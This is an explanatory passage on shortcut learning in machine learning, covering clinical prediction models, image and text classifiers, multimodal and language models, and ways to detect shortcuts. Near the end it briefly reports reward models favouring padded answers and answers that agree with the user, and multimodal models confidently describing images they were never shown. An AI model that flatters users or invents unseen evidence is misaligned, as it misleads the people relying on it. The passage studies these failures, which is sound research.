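*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable if-then rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

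The rule matched the data. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. According to Caruana and colleagues, without hospital care the patients would have been at much higher risk than others.

Asthma influences the outcome here, so it is not strictly a spurious predictor. It makes pneumonia more dangerous, but it also gets the patient into intensive care, which makes death less likely. The second effect was stronger in the training data, but it depends on the hospital's admission policy, which the project was meant to change.

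Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when given intensive care, but 25% would die if sent home, and that 11% of other pneumonia patients die under the usual care. In the notation used earlier, P(death | asthma) is 0.05, but P(death | asthma, do(sent home)) is 0.25. A hospital that used the first number to decide whom to admit would send asthmatic patients home because 5% is lower than 11%, and 25% of them would die. Testing the model on more old records would not reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care.

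The actual reversal might be smaller. Caruana (2017) adds in his *Transparent ML* slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner, and this advantage might survive a change in admissions.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have corrected that pattern, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. The project therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

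Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a more flexible model that people could still read:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here β₀ sets the average risk, each f_j is a curve for one feature, and each f_ij is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can inspect each curve and map separately. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, which combine many decision trees (0.846). It also predicted that asthma lowers the risk of death. A user can correct this by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

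The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they recommend investigating before editing the model. This caution is sensible because the curves show what the model has learned but not why. The asthma pattern attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew, but a misleading pattern that looked plausible might go unnoticed.

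Repairing the model requires outside knowledge too. Deleting the asthma term means assuming that asthma adds no risk, which is probably still too optimistic, and the records contain little evidence about untreated patients from which to estimate a better value. Retraining the model without asthma as an input could also fail, because wheezing is another of the 46 features and the model might use it as a partial substitute.

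### Test orders as predictors

The same pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Presumably doctors had seen no reason to order the test for patients who looked well.

Agniel and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale, with records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They examined 272 kinds of laboratory test and checked whether the patients were alive about three years later. For 233 of the tests, merely having one on file was associated with whether the patient survived, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Most of these tests were associated with a higher risk of death, but 22 were associated with better survival, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

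The timing of a test could predict survival better than its result. Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when their counts were abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order this test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient.

For 210 kinds of test, the researchers could also use the interval since the patient's previous one. Timing or results improved the prediction for 174 of these, and timing did better than results for 118 of those 174 (68%). Timing's advantage depended heavily on the interval. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the best single predictor was the result or its abnormal flag for 126 kinds of test and the hour or day for 118. The models were also deliberately simple, and timing might add much less in a model that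 included diagnoses and drugs.

Biology may explain part of the effect, because some blood values vary with the time of day. Hospital routine also matters. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* notes that hospitals often collect blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. If a hospital takes blood from every inpatient at 4 am, the hour gives little information about any one patient. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such patterns might be useful only at the two hospitals in their study.

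Suppose doctors order a blood test for the 200 of 1,000 patients who worry them. Of those 200, 60 die, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that uses only whether the test was ordered will predict a risk of 30% for tested patients and 5% for the rest, with an AUC of 0.72. If the hospital starts testing everyone, the model will predict 300 deaths instead of 100, and its AUC will fall to 0.5. If a shortage instead forces doctors to order the test for only a random half of the 200, the model will predict a risk of 5% for the other 100, although 30% of them will die.

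Test-ordering habits differ between places and change over time. Agniel and colleagues mention that doctors in Western countries generally use the prostate-specific antigen test more than doctors in Asia, and that more than a dozen countries have campaigns against unnecessary tests. Filling in missing results does not fully hide these habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that estimates missing values before making a prediction but still has partial access to the pattern of measurements.

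Agniel and colleagues do not want researchers to discard the timing of tests. An insurer could reasonably use it as a rough measure of someone's health. It is much less useful to the doctor who ordered the tests, because it reflects the doctor's own suspicion, and a warning based on that comes too late.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used logistic regression and recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* reports that Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

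Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients with 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about one in eight of which involved sepsis.

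Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before use. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Wong and colleagues count the same 183, who had sepsis and did not receive antibiotics in time. Finding them could be valuable, but the model would have raised alerts in 38 stays for each one. The choice of threshold does not explain the low AUC, because AUC is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but could not reduce missed cases.

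The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was imprecise about when sepsis began. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment and care. A model can score well under such a definition by detecting that treatment has begun.

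### Doctors' suspicion and other explanations

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing of the model's predictions. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) summarises the results for about 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 with only the predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 with only those made before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model was therefore almost useless at the stage when a warning could have told doctors something new.

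The time when a patient meets the sepsis criteria is a late cut-off, because doctors had often acted by then. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* (2024), signs of treatment appeared before the criteria were met in 84.8% of sepsis cases.

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". This is plausible because the original model used antibiotics as an input, but the falling AUC doesn't prove it. Early in a stay, fewer test results are available and patients may not yet look ill, so a model that used only temperature and blood pressure would probably also do worse. To isolate the contribution of treatment, researchers could change only the antibiotic orders in the input for the same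 patients at the same moment, much as the skin researchers added ink to the same moles.

Treatment inputs are only one possible reason for the poor result in 2021. Michigan's patients may have differed from those at the three original health systems, and the definition of sepsis had changed. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had reported better patient outcomes with the model under different workflows. Even a weak predictor could improve outcomes, for example if its alerts prompt nurses to check on patients more often, so better outcomes would not show that the model can detect sepsis before doctors do.

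### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on local records. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

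*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The study repeated the test using only predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, which are common steps when doctors suspect sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
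|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before patients met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The AUC barely fell when the researchers removed predictions made after doctors suspected sepsis. This is strong evidence that the new version can detect something before doctors act. The result does not show that antibiotics caused the old version's failure, because Epic changed the model type, the definition of sepsis and the local training at the same time.

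The new version still raises many false alarms. Sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of its high scores. Some correct warnings may also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the criteria that Epic's new version tries to predict, though the survey covered only eight cases. At Emory, the new version's correct warnings came a median of 1.9 hours before patients met those criteria.

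Performance differed considerably between the four systems, and differences in their patients may explain much of this. The AUC was higher where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they develop in hospital. Local procedure also affected the results. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers had to exclude patients who met the criteria before then. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory.

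These differences do not measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves, because every system trained the new version on its own patients. The old version gives a better idea, since it used the same fixed weights everywhere and ran silently on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83, in earlier external validations, but those studies differed in more than the hospital. To calculate the loss, researchers would need the old version's AUC at the three health systems where Epic built it, under the same definition of sepsis.

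### Scores that change care

Doctors are supposed to act on a risk score, and their actions can weaken the association that the model learned. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra care, 40 of the flagged patients would die, as would 45 of the other 900. Doctors give the flagged patients a treatment that halves their risk, so only 20 of them die. Using the score has saved 20 lives, but its AUC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.61. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might conclude that the model had stopped working.

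Retraining on the new records could make things worse by recreating the asthma problem, this time because of the hospital's own risk score. The updated model would estimate these patients' risk of death at 20%. If doctors gave the treatment only to patients with a risk above 25%, they would stop treating this group, and its death rate would return to 40%.

An alert can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the 2026 study, patients counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ damage and doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. Suppose 20 of 100 alerted patients would have met this definition without the alert. If the alert leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for ten more patients whose organ damage has another cause, the share of alerts that appear correct rises from 20% to 30%.

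Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the new version's accuracy in this way. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, and the four systems had kept the same workflow. This is only partly reassuring because the old version was already sending alerts, so if the earlier rates come from that period, they may have been inflated too. The researchers say running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

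## Shortcuts in photographs, text and large language models

Just as a network that can recognise a hospital can use it to predict pneumonia, one that can recognise a landscape can use it to predict which animal is in a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach, and another that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

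### Animals and their backgrounds

Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, which stay in one place and take pictures when they detect heat or movement. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 of these pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on other days at the same locations and at nine new ones. The species were the same throughout the region.

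| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

Each location had its own mix of species, so location is a common cause of the background and the animal:

background ← location → species

If one camera mostly photographs bobcats, a network can improve its accuracy there by learning to recognise the rocks around it. What the network learned about those rocks is useless or misleading at a new location.

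Cropping removes most of the background and halves the gap between familiar and new locations, from 22 points to 11. But cropping also makes small animals larger in the picture, so this doesn't show that the background caused half of the gap. Errors also fell at the familiar locations, where the background should have been helping. The remaining gap could come from the bits of background inside the crop, or from the lighting, the angle or the type of camera. It probably doesn't come from the mix of species, which was similar overall at familiar and new locations. The study measures the failure at new locations well, but not how much of it is due to a background shortcut.

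In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region with unfamiliar species and backgrounds. They suggest finding the animals with a general detector, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still test models on the 2018 pictures. *WildIng* (2026), for example, evaluates a model on them and on pictures from the African savanna.

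### Labels guessed from half of the input

Some of the clearest shortcuts in text occur in data sets for natural language inference. In this task, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build two large data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed premises to paid workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

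In the SNLI dataset, one premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." A worker asked for a hypothesis that contradicted it wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It should be impossible to tell that the hypothesis is a contradiction without seeing the premise. However, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, against 35% for the most common label.

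The workers' writing habits had made the labels predictable. They often used words such as "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, and added a purpose to neutral sentences, as in "to help provide for her family". For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions for SNLI included an example with both of those words, which may have encouraged the habit.

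In these data sets, workers started with the label and chose words to fit it. When people write for other reasons, the word "not" is only weak evidence about whether one sentence contradicts another.

Models that read both sentences seem to have used the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues tested three, and the best was right on 93.4% of the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, but on only 72.7% of the others. Those other items may also be harder for unrelated reasons. Since 72.7% is still far above chance, the model must also have learned something about how the sentences relate.

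Deleting the easy items would not necessarily help, because if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would then indicate one of the other two labels.

The problem was common at the time. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that read only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference data sets. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a data set on which such models do poorly, but making the clues less useful did not make a leading network any better at inference. In the data set's two hardest rounds, the network read both sentences and was right only 43% of the time, about one point better than a version that read only the hypothesis.

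### Word overlap taken for entailment

A model that uses both sentences can also take a shortcut, such as predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that fit this rule and only 261 that break it. They built a test set, HANS, with many items that break it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

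BERT, a leading language model in 2019, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On HANS items where the rule gives the wrong answer, it scored 16% when the hypothesis rearranged the premise's words, as in the example. It scored 4% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, and 16% when it was a complete clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 95% to 99% where the rule gives the right answer, so it answered "entailment" almost every time.

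Other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish the subject of a sentence from its object, so McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which seldom required that ability. When they added 30,000 examples built like the HANS items, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%.

The fix did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. In one test, the added examples included many passive sentences that don't entail the hypothesis but none that do. BERT then got practically all the passive sentences that do entail the hypothesis wrong. It may have learned to label every passive sentence as not entailing the hypothesis.

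### Sentence patterns in large language models

Large language models learn from far more varied text than these networks did, but they can still pick up accidental regularities. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area. In one example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

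In a controlled test, researchers further trained three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on facts from Wikipedia. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern, so facts about countries never used the pattern for facts about genres. The table shows how often the models gave the expected answer when the researchers changed the pattern or the words.

| Model size (parameters) | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Usual pattern, random words |
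|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% | 13% |

The drop in the third column is the best evidence for a shortcut, since those sentences still expressed the right relation. The column with opposites is harder to interpret. A person who read "Where is Paris undefined?" might also assume a mistake and answer "France". In the last column, nonsense like the Paris example usually did not produce the expected answer.

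Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not trained themselves. They could not see GPT-4o's training data, so they counted a sentence pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly when they used the pattern's exact wording. They then tested the same patterns with synonyms. When judging the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o was 69% accurate with patterns counted as familiar and 36% accurate with the others. But any model that is sensitive to wording would do better on patterns it had already handled correctly, whether or not it had seen them in training. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both groups. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models. They also report that sentence patterns from unrelated tasks could make some models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

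### Medical questions answered without the image

The evidence of shortcuts is stronger for newer models that take both text and images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Each question had a short case description and at least one image. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them. On questions from JAMA, it scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them.

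A patient's age and symptoms may point to the diagnosis, so a high score without the image isn't necessarily due to a shortcut. The researchers therefore chose 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image and whose text gave no clue to the answer. Some consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% on the 175 questions with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would have scored 20%.

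In a further test, the researchers replaced the four wrong options with options from other questions. GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%, which is chance, while its score with the image rose to 90.9%, presumably because the new options were easy to rule out. GPT-5's success without images must have depended on the original set of options. Perhaps the wrong options hinted at the right one, or GPT-5 had seen the questions during training.

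In another test, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 questions but changed the image so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A score of 51.7% also means that GPT-5 often did change its answer to fit the new image.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to four leading models from 2025 and six collections of questions about images or videos. Without the images or videos, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. These percentages overstate the problem because they include lucky guesses. For example, one collection consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 75% on it with the scans would be expected to score 50% by guessing at random, which is two-thirds of its original score.

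Their more convincing experiment repeats the hypothesis-only test of 2018. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on a large public set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows that the wording and structure of the questions gave away many of the answers, so a high score on these questions is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

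Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, leaving about a quarter of the questions in each of three collections. GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions. On the remaining questions from a collection covering many academic subjects, its score fell only from 76.0% to 67.1%, so GPT-5.1 clearly used those images.

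The fall to 15.4% probably exaggerates the weakness. The microscopy questions have five options, so if three models guessed independently, the filter would remove 49% of the questions by chance (1 − 0.8³). The filter also keeps questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, and a model that uses both the wording and the image will do especially badly on these. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

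When the researchers asked about images they had not provided, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average, instead of pointing out that they were missing. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from these imaginary scans and photographs were mostly of diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. Someone whose skin photograph fails to upload could therefore receive a cancer diagnosis.

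Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to the training loss. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question makes one answer 95% likely and the image settles it. Using the image then lowers the average loss by only 0.20, compared with 0.69 if the wording gave no hint. The loss also does not penalise a model for answering without an image, because ordinary training data contain no questions with missing or mismatched images.

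Ahmed and colleagues trained models on 3,000 questions, each paired with the right image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and taught them to decline to answer unless the image was right. Across ten open models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models decline some questions they should have answered. One model did this for 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending only on the random seed.

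### Reward models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores answers according to what people are likely to prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r. The usual loss for each pair is

ln(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. If the reward model can tell the two apart only by length, it minimizes its average loss by scoring the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Length may be a reasonable predictor of quality in the raters' data, since longer answers often contain more useful information, but padding an answer doesn't improve it.

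The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This training itself causes a distribution shift, whereas the shift in the earlier examples came from outside, such as from a new hospital or camera location. If padding raises the score, the model's answers become longer than those the raters compared, and extra length may no longer mean better content. Singhal and colleagues reported in 2023 that longer answers accounted for much of the increase in reward during such training. Training with a reward based on length alone produced most of the improvement they found when training with a learned reward model, though their evaluation may also have favoured longer answers.

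Agreement with the user can work in the same way. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views. A reward model that scores such answers highly may correctly predict the raters' choices. In that case, the mistake is using those choices as a proxy for quality, much as billing codes were used as a proxy for sepsis in the first Epic model.

### The coin at the end of the level

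CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. In a 2022 study, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions. The coin was always at the far right of the training levels. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, still jumping over obstacles.

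During training, the CoinRun agent earned the same reward for going right as for fetching the coin, so it could not learn from the reward which one the researchers wanted. Likewise, the network trained on pictures of stars and moons could not learn from them whether shape or position mattered. That network confused stars with moons, whereas the CoinRun agent kept its skills and used them to reach the wrong place. Outside a game, a failure like the agent's could be more dangerous, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

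### Larger models and broader training data

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that much larger data sets still contain shortcuts, because they have systematic biases too. Some later results support this. In the OLMo-2 experiment, switching to another subject's sentence pattern lowered the smallest model's score by 51 points and the largest model's by 54. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes describe missing images more often than older ones do. On the 175 NEJM questions without images, GPT-4o behaved better in this respect than the newer GPT-5. It usually declined to answer, which is the main reason it scored only 3.4%, while GPT-5 answered and scored 37.7%.

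Other results favour larger models and broader training. In the OLMo-2 experiment, the smallest model answered 53% of reworded questions about the usual subject correctly, and the largest answered 84%. On the HANS items with rearranged words, BERT scored only 16%, but three networks without its extensive pretraining scored 1% or 2%. BERT also had a different design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better even under their stricter tests.

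High scores on old tests are weaker evidence of progress because a model may have seen the test examples, or others like them, in training. The HANS examples, for instance, have been public since 2019. Asadi and colleagues found that naming a data set in the request raised the models' accuracy on it, which suggests the models had learned something about that particular test.

The amount of data may matter less than whether the data include exceptions to the shortcut. Tu and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained language models resisted shortcuts better than models trained from scratch because they learned more from a few counterexamples. When counterexamples were scarce, pretraining gave no advantage. This would explain why size did not help OLMo-2 with unfamiliar patterns, since the extra training data contained no exceptions. It also fits the improvements from adding HANS-like sentences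 and randomly placed coins.

Broader data should therefore help most with shortcuts that have many counterexamples in the wider world. The internet has plenty of pictures of cows on beaches, but probably few medical questions paired with the wrong patient's scan. A large network may also memorise the counterexamples and still rely on the shortcut, as in the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs. The answer probably depends on the shortcut and on how closely the counterexamples resemble the cases the model will be used on.

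## Finding a shortcut before a model is used

Developers usually test a model by splitting one data set at random, training on one part and scoring the model on the other. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but it cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut is present in both parts. Suppose tooth colour agrees with the diagnosis in 900 of 1,000 patients and developers train on a random half of them. In nearly every such split, colour will agree with the diagnosis in 440 to 460 of the other 500 patients. A model that uses only tooth colour will therefore score about 90% on patients it was not trained on.

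Cross-validation, which repeats the split several times and averages the scores, has the same weakness. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that every part of the data inherits the same differences between scanners and wards. Keeping all of a patient's images in one part stops the model from recognising individual patients, but not from recognising the hospital. To find a shortcut, developers have to test the model on data where the shortcut's link with the outcome is different, or look for the shortcut directly.

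### Testing at another hospital

For external validation, developers run the finished model unchanged on labelled cases from elsewhere and compare its score with the internal one. If they have data from several hospitals, they can also train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital.

The same procedure works for other groupings. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a review, describes a handwriting model whose developers left out one language at a time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy in each class, fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%. Guessing between two classes would give 50%. Another model in the review, which used brain scans, did not drop in a new setting, scoring 96.4% internally and 98.2% at an outside hospital.

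A model's score can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. Suppose a network uses no shortcut and detects 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones wherever it is used. It finds 88% of tumours at a hospital where 80% are large, but only 70.5% at one where 30% are large. The score falls because the case mix is different, which developers could discover by comparing detection rates for tumours of the same size. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* lists other possible causes, including differences in laboratory reference ranges, the coding of records and clinical workflow.

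A steady score at an outside hospital can also mislead, because that hospital may share the shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues warn. Chest drains are one shortcut that hospitals may share. The best place to test a model is therefore one where developers have reason to think the suspected link is weaker. A score may also hold steady because the outside cases are easier. Ong Ly and colleagues found that models consistently transferred better to the NIH chest X-rays than to two other collections, perhaps because the NIH cases were less complex.

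### Comparing groups of patients

Developers can divide the test cases by sex, ward, scanner or the presence of a chest drain, and score the model on each group. The most informative groups are those where the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. This test requires a record of each case's group and enough cases in each group. Gaur and colleagues, for example, had too few Black participants with cancer.

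The choice of metric matters too, because developers who compare only the AUC within each hospital can miss a shortcut. Suppose a network adds a fixed amount to the score of every X-ray from hospital A because pneumonia was more common there in the training data. This doesn't change the ranking of hospital A's patients, so the AUC within each hospital is the same with or without the shortcut. But at a single alert threshold, the network raises more false alarms at hospital A and misses more cases at hospital B.

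*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats shortcut learning as a problem of calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks. A model with a shortcut overestimates risk in one group and underestimates it in the other, but developers need test data with a weaker link between group and disease to see this. If 40% of hospital A's patients and 5% of hospital B's have pneumonia, average predictions of 40% and 5% are correct. In a test set with a rate of 20% at both hospitals, a model that uses the hospital as a shortcut would tend to overestimate the risk at A and underestimate it at B.

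### Hiding or editing part of the input

If a model can still predict the diagnosis when developers hide the part of the image that should reveal it, the rest of the image must contain a clue. For pneumonia, they could cover the lungs and train a new network on what remains. An AUC well above 0.5 would mean that the background predicts the disease. Giving classifiers only the hypothesis and asking medical questions without their images are versions of this test.

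A new network trained on X-rays with the lungs covered may score above chance by using legitimate clues, since the heart is still visible and the outline of the covered area shows the lungs' size. Even if the new network finds a shortcut, the original model may not use it. Developers can test the original model on the covered images instead, but it has never seen an image with a hole in it, so the hole itself may change the prediction. A score near chance does not rule out a shortcut either, because a scanner's texture may run through the lungs as well.

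Editing inputs provides more direct evidence. Developers change one attribute, leave everything else alone and see whether the prediction changes, as in the experiments with ink on moles and markers on X-rays. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits chest X-rays by combining a medical image generator with an existing image editor. Its results indicate that leading networks that look for many diseases at once may use shortcuts, possibly by treating one finding as a sign of another.

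An edit can test only an attribute that somebody has thought of, and it may change more than intended. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared artificial edits with real ones. Software builds a CT image from the scanner's raw measurements using a filter called a kernel, which makes the image softer or sharper. An American screening trial had kept soft and sharp versions of the same scans, and Soliman ran one lung-nodule detector on both. Changing the kernel moved 8 of 155 nodules (5.2%) across a size threshold that doctors use to plan follow-up, but did not detectably change the detector's confidence.

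Simulating the change of kernel shifted the measured diameters by about 1 mm, against 0.27 mm in the real pairs, but changed a measure of the image's fine texture only about an eighth as much as in reality. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overestimated the effect on diameter and underestimated the effect on texture.

### Metadata and internal features

Image files usually come with metadata, such as the scanner's make, the date and the patient's position. Developers can train a simple classifier to predict the outcome from the metadata alone. If it succeeds, anything in the image that reveals the metadata could serve as a shortcut. Zech and colleagues' trivial model, which used only each patient's hospital, was a test of this kind. The test takes little compute, and *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* recommends running it before training a network.

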